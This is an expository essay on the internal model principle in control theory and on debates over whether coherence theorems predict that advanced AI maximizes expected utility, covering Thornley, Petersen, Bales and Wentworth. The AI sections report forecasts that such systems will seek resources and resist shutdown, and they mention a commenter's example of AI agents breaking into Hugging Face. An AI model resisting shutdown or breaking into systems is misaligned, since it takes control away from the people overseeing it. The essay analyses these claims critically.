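A feedback controller receives an error signal, the difference between what it should achieve and what is happening, and acts to reduce it. The internal model principle is, roughly, that a feedback controller that removes the error completely must contain a copy of whatever process generates the disturbances. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known of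 these, for linear systems, in the mid-1970s.

For example, suppose a steady draft would leave a room 4 degrees below its target temperature if the heater were off. A simple controller supplies heat in proportion to the current error. If it supplies 3 degrees of warmth for each degree of error, the room settles 1 degree below the target, because the heater makes up 3 of the 4 degrees lost to the draft. If it supplies 9 degrees of warmth for each degree of error, the room settles 0.4 degrees below. A stronger response shrinks the error but never eliminates it, because this controller supplies no heat when the error is zero.

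Engineers solve the problem with integral action, which means that the controller adds up past errors. Suppose that once an hour, after the room has settled, the controller raises the heater's output by half the remaining shortfall:

| Hour | Heater's output, in degrees | Shortfall, in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

The shortfall approaches zero and the heater's output approaches 4 degrees, which is the amount the draft removes. The controller then receives no error signal, but it still stores the number 4 and continues to supply the heat. The controller contains a model of the draft in the sense that, when there is no error, the stored number follows the same rule as the draft, which is to stay the same.

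A controller that an engineer had permanently set to 4 degrees would keep the room just as warm. But if wear cut the heater's power by a fifth, this controller would leave the room 0.8 degrees too cold, while the one with integral action would raise its setting to 5 and again remove the error. Francis and Wonham's theorem concerns this kind of robustness. If a controller keeps the error at zero even when the equipment it controls changes in arbitrary ways, the controller must take the error as an input and contain a model of the signals from outside.

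A different disturbance requires a different model. If the draft rose and fell in a regular daily wave, a controller that only added up past errors would always correct a little late. To remove the error, it would also need a component that oscillates with the same period. Sontag suggests that the body's daily clocks may be internal models of day and night in this sense.

Conant and Ashby had dismissed control by error as "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They argued that it can never be perfect, because a cow whose brain reacts only to a fall in its blood temperature has to cool down first. The heater also starts with an error of 4 degrees, but it can remove the error because the draft is predictable, so past errors contain all the information the controller will need. If the draft changed at random every hour, the controller would never catch up.

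### The abstract version

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the principle without differential equations or any assumption of linearity. There are three parts: a plant, which is the thing to be controlled, a controller, and an exosystem, which is the outside world that generates the disturbances. Each moves from one state to the next by fixed rules, and neither the plant nor the controller affects the exosystem. Wonham makes four assumptions:

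- **Internal stability:** eventually, the exosystem's state determines the states of the plant and the controller.
- **Perfect regulation:** the whole system ends up in a set of target states and stays there.
- **Error feedback:** as long as the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
- **Detectability:** somebody who knew the rules and watched the controller for long enough could work out the exosystem's state.

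Under these assumptions, each exosystem state eventually corresponds to its own controller state, and this correspondence holds as the two states change. To prove this, suppose that two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state while regulation was perfect. By error feedback, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases, so no one could distinguish the two exosystem states by watching the controller, which contradicts detectability. In the drafty room, a draft of 4 degrees corresponds to a stored 4 and a draft of 3 degrees to a stored 3, and these numbers stay constant.

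This argument is so short that its assumptions may seem to contain the conclusion already. A reader raised that objection in the comments on *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood's explanation of the theorem. Harwood replied that this "sounds about right", and that the interesting claim is that working controllers meet the assumptions. Wonham gives some support for this claim by deriving error feedback from robustness instead of assuming it. The derivation requires regulation to stay perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the exosystem and the plant.

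Detectability is also a weaker condition than it might seem. Wonham notes that we can drop it if we replace the exosystem with the part of it that is observable from the controller. But if the controller never changes, like the commuter who always takes her umbrella, that part has only one state, so the controller counts as having a "model" of it even though the model contains no information.

The principle has been more useful in biology, where it suggests what to look for in a cell. Sontag applies it to Wentworth's example, the bacterium *E. coli*. When the concentration of a chemical around the bacterium changes, the activity of the enzymes that control its motors changes briefly and then returns to its usual level. If the activity returns to that level for every constant concentration, the principle predicts that something in the cell adds up the deviations from it, as the heater's controller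 does.

In the chemical model that Sontag examines, this quantity is the total concentration of receptors, bound and unbound. It changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the enzymes' activity and its usual level, so it stops changing only when the difference is zero. Sontag could find this quantity without the theorem because the equations were already available. But the principle could help biologists rule out some candidate models of a cell that adapts in this way. *Internal models in control, biology and neuroscience*, a tutorial by Huang, Isidori and colleagues (2019), extends the discussion to the nervous system.

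### The bicycle spring and the rock

Thobani argues that the internal model principle, like the good regulator theorem, calls too many things models. Thobani's example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over uneven ground. The ground under the front wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Thobani stipulates that the changes in the ground's height halve at each step until they are very small, and then stop. The length of the spring depends one-to-one on the height of the ground, and the spring stops changing when the ground does. All of Wonham's assumptions hold, so the spring counts as an internal model of the terrain.

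Thobani objects that nothing uses the spring to represent the terrain. Its length matches the ground's height only because the ground is pushing on it at that moment, so it could not stand in for the terrain if the two were separated.

One could amend the principle to require that the exosystem has no causal influence on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, a low one drags it to the seabed, and later waves never affect it. The rock also contains a clock, a regular pattern of radiation. If we group together the states "on the beach at an even time" and "on the seabed at an odd time", the rock is in this group exactly when the wave is high. By the amended criteria the rock is a model of the waves, though the model plays no part in what the rock does and nobody could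 read it without already knowing how to group the states.

Thobani holds that a real model must make predictions that represent something in the world, and that the agent must be able to use them to guide its behavior. The model may also have to be decouplable, meaning that the agent can run it at least to some degree without outside input. Some cognitive scientists reject the first requirement. For example, Maxwell Ramstead and two colleagues argued in 2020 that an organism's model of its environment lies in the dynamics of the organism itself, including its actions. Thobani thinks they would need some other way to exclude springs and rocks.

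Control theorists have a good reply to part of this. Sontag had already observed that every theorem of this type needs some condition to exclude trivial systems, such as one whose output is always zero. The sloped golf green is such a system. Sontag requires the output to reflect sudden changes in the input, and Francis and Wonham require robustness. A putter fixed at 63 degrees fails both conditions, because moving the hole does not affect the outcome and a differently sloped green would ruin the shot.

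The bicycle is less of a regulator than it seems. It ends up level because the ground becomes flat, and it would do the same with a rigid bar in place of the spring. Sontag's theorem requires disturbances that keep returning close to their earlier values, and Thobani's terrain doesn't meet this requirement. Wonham's abstract version has no such requirement, so the example does show a weakness in that version, but a control theorist could add the requirement without losing the cases that matter in engineering.

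The rock is harder to exclude by adding conditions on the disturbance, but the principle is about regulators, and the rock regulates nothing. In the drafty room, the stored 4 keeps the room warm, and erasing it would bring the error back. The controller uses the number to succeed at its task and needs no outside signal while regulation is perfect, so it comes fairly close to meeting Thobani's stricter definition.

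This reply defends the principle as engineering, but it doesn't support citing the principle as proof that brains need models. The heater's model consists of one number and the rule that the number stays the same. It can't be used to predict what would happen if someone opened a window. Wonham writes that the principle represents "only a primitive 'intelligence'" and leaves learning and problem-solving open. To apply the principle to a brain, one would have to show that the brain regulates something perfectly, in surroundings that follow fixed rules, and that it receives no outside signal when there is no error. Natural selection doesn't require any of this, because an animal survives if it regulates well enough.

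In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) asked whether control theorists and cognitive scientists mean the same thing by "model". They defined one system as a model of another if there is a map from the states of the second onto those of the first that preserves how the states change. Several states of the world may correspond to one state of the model, so the model can leave out detail. They proved that whenever a controller has an internal model in the control theorists' sense, one can also interpret it as a Bayesian reasoner with beliefs about a hidden state. But this reasoner is very limited, because although its beliefs change over time to keep up with the world, observations never affect them. Most cognitive scientists who describe the brain as Bayesian mean that it learns from what it observes.

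## The coherence argument about advanced AI and the objection that no theorem supports it

Psychologists and roboticists have cited the good regulator theorem to predict what a brain or a robot must contain. AI researchers have similarly used the theorems of decision theory to predict how advanced machines will behave. They argue that an advanced AI will act as if it maximized expected utility, because otherwise it would sometimes give up things it values for nothing. Since about 2007, this coherence argument has been part of the case that such machines could be dangerous.

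### From microeconomics to a forecast about machines

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro seems to have been the first to make the argument. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improving machines will converge on a design from von Neumann's work on microeconomics and acquire four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. A talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007) gives the reasoning. Whether the machine starts out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover, it tries to remove its vulnerabilities as it improves itself. These are the places where it could suffer a loss or even die, and by removing them it ends up as the rational agent of economics.

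This is a selection argument in which self-improvement is the selection process. Omohundro also offered a proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". If the proof had worked, it would have connected the representation theorem to a penalty for violating its axioms.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made the argument well known. His 2019 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* still heads the list of posts on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page. The usual version runs as follows:

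1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is at least as good in every respect it cares about and better in at least one.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So these systems will act as if they maximized expected utility.

Writers on AI risk often add that such a system will probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

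### Shah's objection and the defenders' answer

In 2018, Rohin Shah objected to this last addition. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's objection to two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that an agent can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. Fernandez considers this argument sound but thinks it misses an important connection between maximizing a utility function and being goal-directed.

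The objection also applies to money pumps. The trader with circular preferences has lost by her own standards only if she wants the dollars and doesn't value the trades themselves. A tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home also ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip. If we add Shah's assumption of a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake, some behavior is wasteful, and we can use the argument to predict that a capable agent will avoid it.

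Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that a prediction can be useful without ruling anything out, as long as it makes some behavior more likely. She also points out that a utility function may fit an agent's behavior without describing its actual motives. Suppose an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the first membership offered. An observer could suppose that the program prefers exactly this series of deals. But if it actually has separate preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program or its makers then have a reason to change it.

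Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that works for something one day and against it the next achieves less than one that consistently does one or the other. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes much more about the agent than the theorems do. The agent must have something like preferences, and somebody must be able to notice and correct conflicts between them. Grace accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature without anything like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concedes that coherence is logically consistent with any behavior.

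The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's essay. One commenter argued that reinforcement learning would eliminate any preference for running in circles, because it rewards an AI based on later outcomes. The commenter's example was the recent break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another commenter replied that this was a good argument and that it supplied the premise Shah had found missing, that the AI cares about outcomes. That premise may well be true of systems trained this way, but the evidence for it comes from machine learning, not decision theory.

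### What the cited theorems establish

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the argument's first premise instead. He examined the results that writers on AI had cited for this premise and found that none establishes it.

| Theorem | Is there a penalty for violating it? | Why it doesn't establish the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey (another representation theorem) | No | Completeness is one of the axioms |
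| Cox's theorem, which derives probabilities from axioms about degrees of belief | No | It doesn't cover preferences |
| Dutch book theorems | Yes, a sure loss | They constrain credences, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Yes, a dominated rule | It assumes complete and transitive preferences between outcomes |

Completeness is the main difficulty. No utility function can represent the preferences of an agent who leaves some pairs of options unranked, because a utility function ranks every pair. A theorem that assumes completeness can't show that such an agent will lose anything. Even the complete class theorem, which comes closest to what the argument needs, has this limitation.

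Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro inferred that an agent without circular preferences must rank all its options, but such an agent can still leave some pairs unranked. Omohundro's argument about gambles also resembles an argument by Green that assumed all the other axioms to derive the independence axiom.

### The money pump for completeness

A money pump could still fill the gap if it showed that agents with incomplete preferences lose money. To see how one might work, suppose the trader can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either one. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make her choose the egg. If she can't rank them, the extra dollar may not make her prefer the egg to the album. She would rather have the egg with a dollar than the egg alone, but she ranks neither against the album.

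Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The pump, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang in 1997, has two steps:

1. The trader has A and may swap it for B.
2. If she does, she may swap B for A−.

Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she may well make both. She would then have only the egg, although she could have kept the egg and the dollar. But she can also refuse either swap without going against her preferences, whereas a trader with circular preferences wants to make each swap.

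She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, this policy forbids A−, so she keeps the album.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the policy forbids option Y because she likes it less than X, which she turned down. If she likes Z less than Y, she also likes Z less than X, so the policy forbids Z as well and never makes her take Z when she could have had Y. The only remaining problem would be if the policy forbade everything still on offer. She would avoid that situation by keeping X, because she would have foreseen that giving it up could lead only to something worse.

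Gustafsson had devised a stronger pump, in which a trader with incomplete preferences has to take the loss. Like his pump for circular preferences, it relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which makes options she has already passed up irrelevant. So once she has swapped A for B, swapping B for A− is not irrational, since she doesn't prefer B to A−. But the two swaps together leave her worse off than she needed to be, so one of them must have been irrational, and it can only be the first. Gustafsson concludes that she is rationally required to keep A whenever giving it up would lead to a choice between A− and B, and the stronger pump uses this requirement to force her into a loss.

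Thornley replies that a forecast about machines needs a different principle, namely that their choices will not in fact depend on options they can no longer reach. A machine that followed his policy would be a counterexample, and it would have good reason to follow it because the policy protects it from every money pump of this kind.

In the comments on the post, Gustafsson called the policy a form of resolute choice, or sticking to a plan, which he had already criticized in his book. He argued that once the trader holds the album, she has no reason to refuse A− just because she could have kept A. He added that she could also escape the pump by completing her preferences, so the pump alone is no reason to adopt the policy. Thornley was willing to grant the first point, because he needed to claim only that advanced machines might behave this way, whether or not it would be rational.

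Gustafsson's second point matters more for a selection theorem. A process that eliminates agents who lose the dollar would spare an agent with complete preferences, but it would also spare one with incomplete preferences and a good memory. We can't tell from the pump which of the two the process would produce.

### Replies from the forums

Many commenters objected to Thornley's title. They said that the cited results are real theorems about consistency and that theorems always have assumptions. One commenter compared the post to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem, the best-known one, has assumptions that somebody might reject.

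Shah offered a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from world A to world B, and from B to C, then it would have to be paid to move from C back to A. Shah acknowledged that this assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences.

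Shah and Thornley eventually agreed about what the theorems prove. Shah still thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd and that earlier critics had already made the point about completeness. He also argued that nobody should expect a plain-English summary to list every assumption. Thornley's title overstates the case, because the Dutch book and complete class theorems are coherence theorems in any ordinary sense. But the coherence argument needs its first premise exactly as stated, and no theorem on Thornley's list establishes it.

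Another commenter tried to supply the missing step by combining the complete class theorem with money pumps for transitivity and completeness. Whenever the agent has no preference between two goods, the commenter would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a pump, since the agent presumably wouldn't object. Someone else replied that an agent who prefers not to lose money might well object. So the proposed theorem depends on an extra assumption about what agents do when they have no preference, which is the point in dispute.

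Other commenters defended incomplete preferences as sensible for any agent with limited computing power. One suggested that ranking every pair of options might take a hundred times as much thought, and that an agent ranking them arbitrarily to save time might form circular preferences.

A more serious reply is that the policy completes the agent's preferences in practice. After giving up A for the album, the trader acts as if she preferred the album to A−. Thornley agreed that an agent would act as if its preferences were complete once it had turned down a wide enough range of options, but he said this might take a very long time or never happen.

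Until then, an observer who knew something about what the trader wants could detect the gap. Suppose she chooses the egg over the album and later agrees to swap the egg for the album, so she apparently has no strict preference between them. If she then refuses to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, she can't be indifferent either, because an indifferent trader would have accepted the swap for the extra dollar.

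### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) formalized this defense in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a response to Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). There, Wentworth withdrew his earlier view and argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

Petersen's agent compares whole plans. It discards any plan it likes less than another available plan. Among those that remain, it avoids any plan that was already worse than another at an earlier stage. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences (strict preference or indifference) contains a strict preference.

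Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. If the agent simply makes a new plan at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof does not need this restriction if the agent reasons backwards from the end.

He also examined the worry that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but this doesn't mean it prefers that one. Petersen argues that if no new options appear, the agent's preferences never become more complete. If options appear that the agent had not been aware of, its preferences can become somewhat more complete, but the number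 of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how much.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this just moves all of the completion to the moment when the agent picks its plan. The objection doesn't affect the theorems about losses, but it could matter for Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to design a machine that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. If the machine filled every gap in its preferences as soon as it made a plan, it might behave much like a machine with complete preferences, which may resist being shut down.

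### Bales on whether exploitation matters

The coherence argument reached an academic journal when *Philosophical Studies* accepted *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023). Like Thornley, Bales denies that every axiom has a money pump, but on different grounds. He suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds, at least for modeling an AI's behavior. His counterexample is continuity, for which Gustafsson offered only "almost" a money pump. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad would violate this axiom, and it isn't clear that anyone could exploit that AI.

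Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation in general. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Apparently this does companies little harm, or majority voting has advantages that make up for it. Intelligence may not help either, since many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms.

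Exploitable preferences do harm only if other agents exploit them or events happen to cause the same losses. Someone can also take advantage of an AI with consistent preferences by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market. Laibson and Yariv's theorem that competing exploiters leave each other nothing to collect would strengthen Bales's argument, but he doesn't cite it.

Making an AI consistent also takes effort that developers could put into making it better at something else, and an agent with a detailed picture of the world can't feasibly compute expected utilities for everything. An AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of these preferences and might, for example, pay to get A instead of C. By the original AI's standards, the successor would be paying for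 something worse.

Finally, Bales repeats Shah's point that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any behavior, so the conclusion is informative only if we know something about the AI's utility function. He still thinks a weaker argument works, in which the threat of exploitation probably moves AI systems somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often encounter. Grace's position is similar, and neither of them can estimate how large this effect is.

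### What has been proved and what specialists already knew

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent whose credences violate the probability axioms, and who bets at her own prices, can suffer a sure loss | Theorem |
| With complete preferences between outcomes and finitely many states, every undominated decision rule minimizes expected loss for some prior | Theorem |
| An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies | Theorem, for agents that plan as Petersen describes |
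| Rationality requires complete preferences | Philosophical argument that depends on separability |
| Advanced AI will act as if it maximized expected utility | Forecast that depends on training, costs and who might exploit it |
| Such an AI will seek resources and resist shutdown | Forecast that also depends on what the AI wants |

Decision theorists would have learned little from Thornley's main point. They knew that completeness was an axiom, and Aumann had studied preferences without it in 1962. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue for revising the theory to accommodate them. Decision theorists also knew about the money pump, and Gustafsson had already discussed the policy that avoids it. Thornley, who never said that the policy was new, corrected a mistake among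 writers on AI and separated the question of what rationality requires from the question of what machines will do.

Petersen's theorems are the clearest mathematical addition. He took the condition on circles from Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura and based his choice rule on one by Richard Bradley, but the proofs about sequences of choices are his own.

Philosophers are now debating how agents with incomplete preferences should choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and somebody then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to take it. But whichever way the coin landed, the trader has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so it also seems permissible to take the right one. *Stochastic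 Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Tomi Francis and Gustafsson, argues that she must take the left box.

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents another puzzle about such gambles and asks whether it shows that rationality requires complete preferences. Such an argument could succeed even against an agent that remembers what it has turned down, because it involves only a single choice. But it would be an argument about rationality, so a forecast about machines would also need a reason to expect them to be rational in this sense.

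## Incomplete preferences and agents made of subagents

Two years before proposing the selection theorem program, Wentworth suggested in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that an agent with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee of subagents. Each subagent has an ordinary utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if no subagent opposes it. Wentworth's list of selection theorems includes this as the "subagents argument". Economists had studied a very similar rule since the 1980s. In 2023, Wentworth himself argued that such a committee has a reason to turn into a single utility maximizer.

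### A committee with two members

Consider again the trader who can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album. Suppose she acts like a committee of two, with these utilities:

| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| A, the egg and a dollar | 3 | 1 |
| B, the album | 1 | 3 |
| A−, the egg alone | 2 | 1 |

If she holds A and somebody offers B, the first member vetoes the swap because it would take that member from 3 to 1. If she holds B and somebody offers A−, the second member vetoes the swap for the same reason. So nobody can lead her from A through B to A−. If she starts with A−, however, she accepts A, because the first member gains and the second is indifferent.

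No single utility function predicts these choices. If B had a higher utility than A, she would swap A for B, and if A had a higher utility, she would swap B for A, but she refuses both swaps. If A and B had equal utility, B would have a higher utility than A−, and she would swap A− for B, but the first member vetoes that swap too.

Wentworth proved that a committee exists whenever an agent's preferences contain no cycles. He draws an arrow from each option to any option the agent would trade it for, and counts the agent as preferring Y to X if a chain of arrows leads from X to Y. This definition makes preferences transitive. The proof is short when there are finitely many options. If the agent doesn't rank a pair of options, its preferences can be extended to a complete ranking that puts the first option ahead, and to another that puts the second ahead. Each of these complete rankings becomes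 a member of the committee. All the members share every preference the agent has, and for every pair it leaves unranked, some members disagree.

The smallest number of members needed is the "order dimension" of the preferences, a concept the mathematicians Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941. The trader's preferences have an order dimension of two.

The proof covers only choices without uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that, with uncertainty, a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers could represent any efficient system, but said he hadn't started work on this and called it "a wide-open problem".

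### Choices that depend on the route

Wentworth was mainly interested in agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their current state. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. To describe this person, Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. The person can't trade one of these states for the other, and so has no preference between them. The preferences are now incomplete but not circular, and a committee of subagents can represent them.

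Splitting states in this way allows a committee to represent a lot of behavior. In the comments, Wentworth agreed that a committee can represent a system that goes around a circle, notices, and stops, because its memory has changed even if its possessions haven't. But a committee could also represent the trader who paid a dollar for each swap of gold, oil and wheat if she noticed only after three rounds, when she had lost nine dollars. So a system that a committee can represent can still be wasteful, even if every system that avoids waste can be represented by a committee.

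Another commenter worried that people who talk about subagents in the mind mean actual parts, whereas the theorem concerns only behavior. Wentworth conjectured in reply that animals would rarely evolve to behave as if they were made of subagents unless they actually were. He reasoned that most small changes to an animal built from subagents produce another such animal, whose choices are still not circular, while almost any change to an animal built differently could make its choices circular.

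### Utility theory without completeness

Wentworth also describes a "weak" utility function, which gives a higher number to whatever the agent prefers but may also put unranked options in some order. He knew of no standard term for it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had developed the same idea for lotteries. Adding the two members' utilities, for example, gives 4 for A, 4 for B and 3 for A−. If the trader always maximized this sum, she would never choose something she liked less than another available option. But nobody could tell from the sums alone that she ranks A above A− and doesn't rank B above it. (Not all of the original paper was right: Aumann (1964), a correction under the same title, withdrew one of its theorems as stated and gave conditions under which it holds.)

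To keep the missing information, one needs several functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, published in 2004, proved that the other standard axioms guarantee such a set. Suppose the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of prizes does, or all the sums from $0 to $100. The agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy three conditions:

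- She likes every lottery at least as much as itself, and her preferences are transitive.
- They satisfy the independence axiom.
- They are continuous: if she likes each lottery in one sequence at least as much as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

The theorem is that her preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

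she likes p at least as much as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of lottery p according to u. If her preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and we are back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The set is unique apart from changes that can't affect unanimity, such as adding an average of two functions already in it.

With finitely many prizes, the proof is geometric, like Wald's. A lottery is a list of probabilities. By the independence axiom, whether lottery p is at least as good as lottery q depends only on the direction of p − q. The directions that count as improvements form a closed convex cone, and any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space corresponds to one utility function.

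| | *Why Subagents?* | Dubra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | States of the system, including hidden ones | Lotteries over prizes |
| Assumptions | No circles; transitivity by definition | Transitivity, independence, continuity |
| Reason for the assumptions | An agent that goes in circles wastes resources | None; they are axioms |
| Conclusion | The agent prefers whatever a committee would accept | The agent prefers whatever has at least as high an expected utility on every function |
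| What the members' numbers mean | Only their order matters | The sizes of the differences matter too |
| Uniqueness | Many different committees may fit | Essentially one set fits |
| What happens without a preference | The agent keeps what it has | The theorem doesn't cover this |

The difference in the fifth row of the table affects which gambles a trader should accept. A coin toss between A and B gives both members an expected utility of 2, so if the numbers are genuine utilities, a trader with A− should accept the toss even though she refuses B. In Wentworth's version, we could change the first member's utility for A− from 2 to 2.9 without affecting any trade between the three options, but the first member would then reject the toss.

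### Bewley's rule for keeping what one has

Economists have also studied the case in the last row of the table. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops completeness from a version of Savage's theory and adds an assumption of "inertia", under which the agent has a status quo and accepts an alternative only if she prefers it.

Bewley's agent has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and she prefers an option only if it has a higher expected utility under all of them. In effect, she is a committee whose members share a utility function but assign different probabilities to events. Suppose the trader thinks that the probability of a drought is somewhere between 20 and 40 percent, and that a dollar is always worth the same to her. She will buy a ticket that pays $100 in a drought if it costs less than $20, sell one for more than $40, and do neither at prices in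 between.

The journal version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), treats making inertia precise and defending its rationality as a central problem. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, worked in the opposite direction. He derived the set of probability distributions from the assumption that the agent favors whatever she already has, together with conditions such as continuity and a limited form of independence. He cites an experiment in which people given a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it rather than exchange it for one with known odds.

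Ortoleva's agent can also choose when she has no status quo. She combines her expected utilities under the different distributions into one score, and uses the same score to choose between several options that all beat her status quo. When a reader asked Wentworth which pizza topping the committee would choose if it held neither and had to pick one, he answered that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on the system's internal structure.

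*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) is the closest match to Wentworth's committee, which it predates by 14 years. The paper starts from observed choices among finitely many options. As Ortoleva describes the result, the agent leaves her status quo only for an option that beats it on each of several utility functions, which is essentially the committee's rule.

### Why a market has no representative agent

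Wentworth's favorite example of a committee is a financial market. Economists say a market has a representative agent if its total demand is what a single consumer with everyone's combined wealth would choose. In general it doesn't have one. Suppose one trader spends 80 percent of her money on wheat and the rest on oil, while another spends 20 percent on wheat and the rest on oil. If each has $100, they spend $100 on wheat between them. If $50 then passes from the second trader to the first, they spend 0.8 × $150 + 0.2 × $50 = $130 on wheat. Prices and total wealth haven't changed, so no single consumer's demand could match both totals.

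The economist W. M. Gorman worked out when this problem disappears. Let v be the highest utility that consumer i can reach with income m at prices p. Total demand is independent of who has the money if, for a suitable choice of utility scales,

v_i(p, m) = a_i(p) + b(p) × m,

where the function b is the same for everyone. In practice, this means that all consumers would divide an extra dollar among the goods in the same way. The two traders violate the condition, since one would spend 80 cents of it on wheat and the other 20.

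In *Why Subagents?*, the distribution of wealth is the market's hidden state. Two histories can lead to the same prices and the same total holdings but leave different people rich, and the market will then respond differently to the next offer. The market can't rank one distribution of wealth above another, because traders will never agree to give their money away. It therefore behaves like a committee. (Markets of Kelly bettors are an exception, since they behave like one Bayesian.)

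It is less clear that economists had proved exactly what Wentworth needs. A commenter who searched the literature with a colleague found no general proof that markets lack a utility function, and suspected that economists mean something narrower by "representative agent". Gorman's condition concerns total demand at given prices. It leaves open whether some complete ranking could explain a market's whole series of trades, though the wheat example suggests why it might not.

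### The argument that committees merge

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the committee does follow a dominated strategy after all. They credited the argument to "Nate", presumably the alignment researcher Nate Soares. In their example, John and David share a pizza and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they are offered only those two trades, they stay with mushroom.

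They could escape by first signing a contract in which each gives up a veto. The trader's two members can do the same. Suppose she is equally likely to start with A− or B. If she has A−, there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will offer her B. If she has B, somebody will certainly offer her A.

| Contract | Chance of ending with A−, B, A | First member's expected utility | Second member's expected utility |
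|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 25%, 25%, 50% | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| First gives up the veto; a coin toss decides for the second | 25%, 50%, 25% | 1.75 | 2 |

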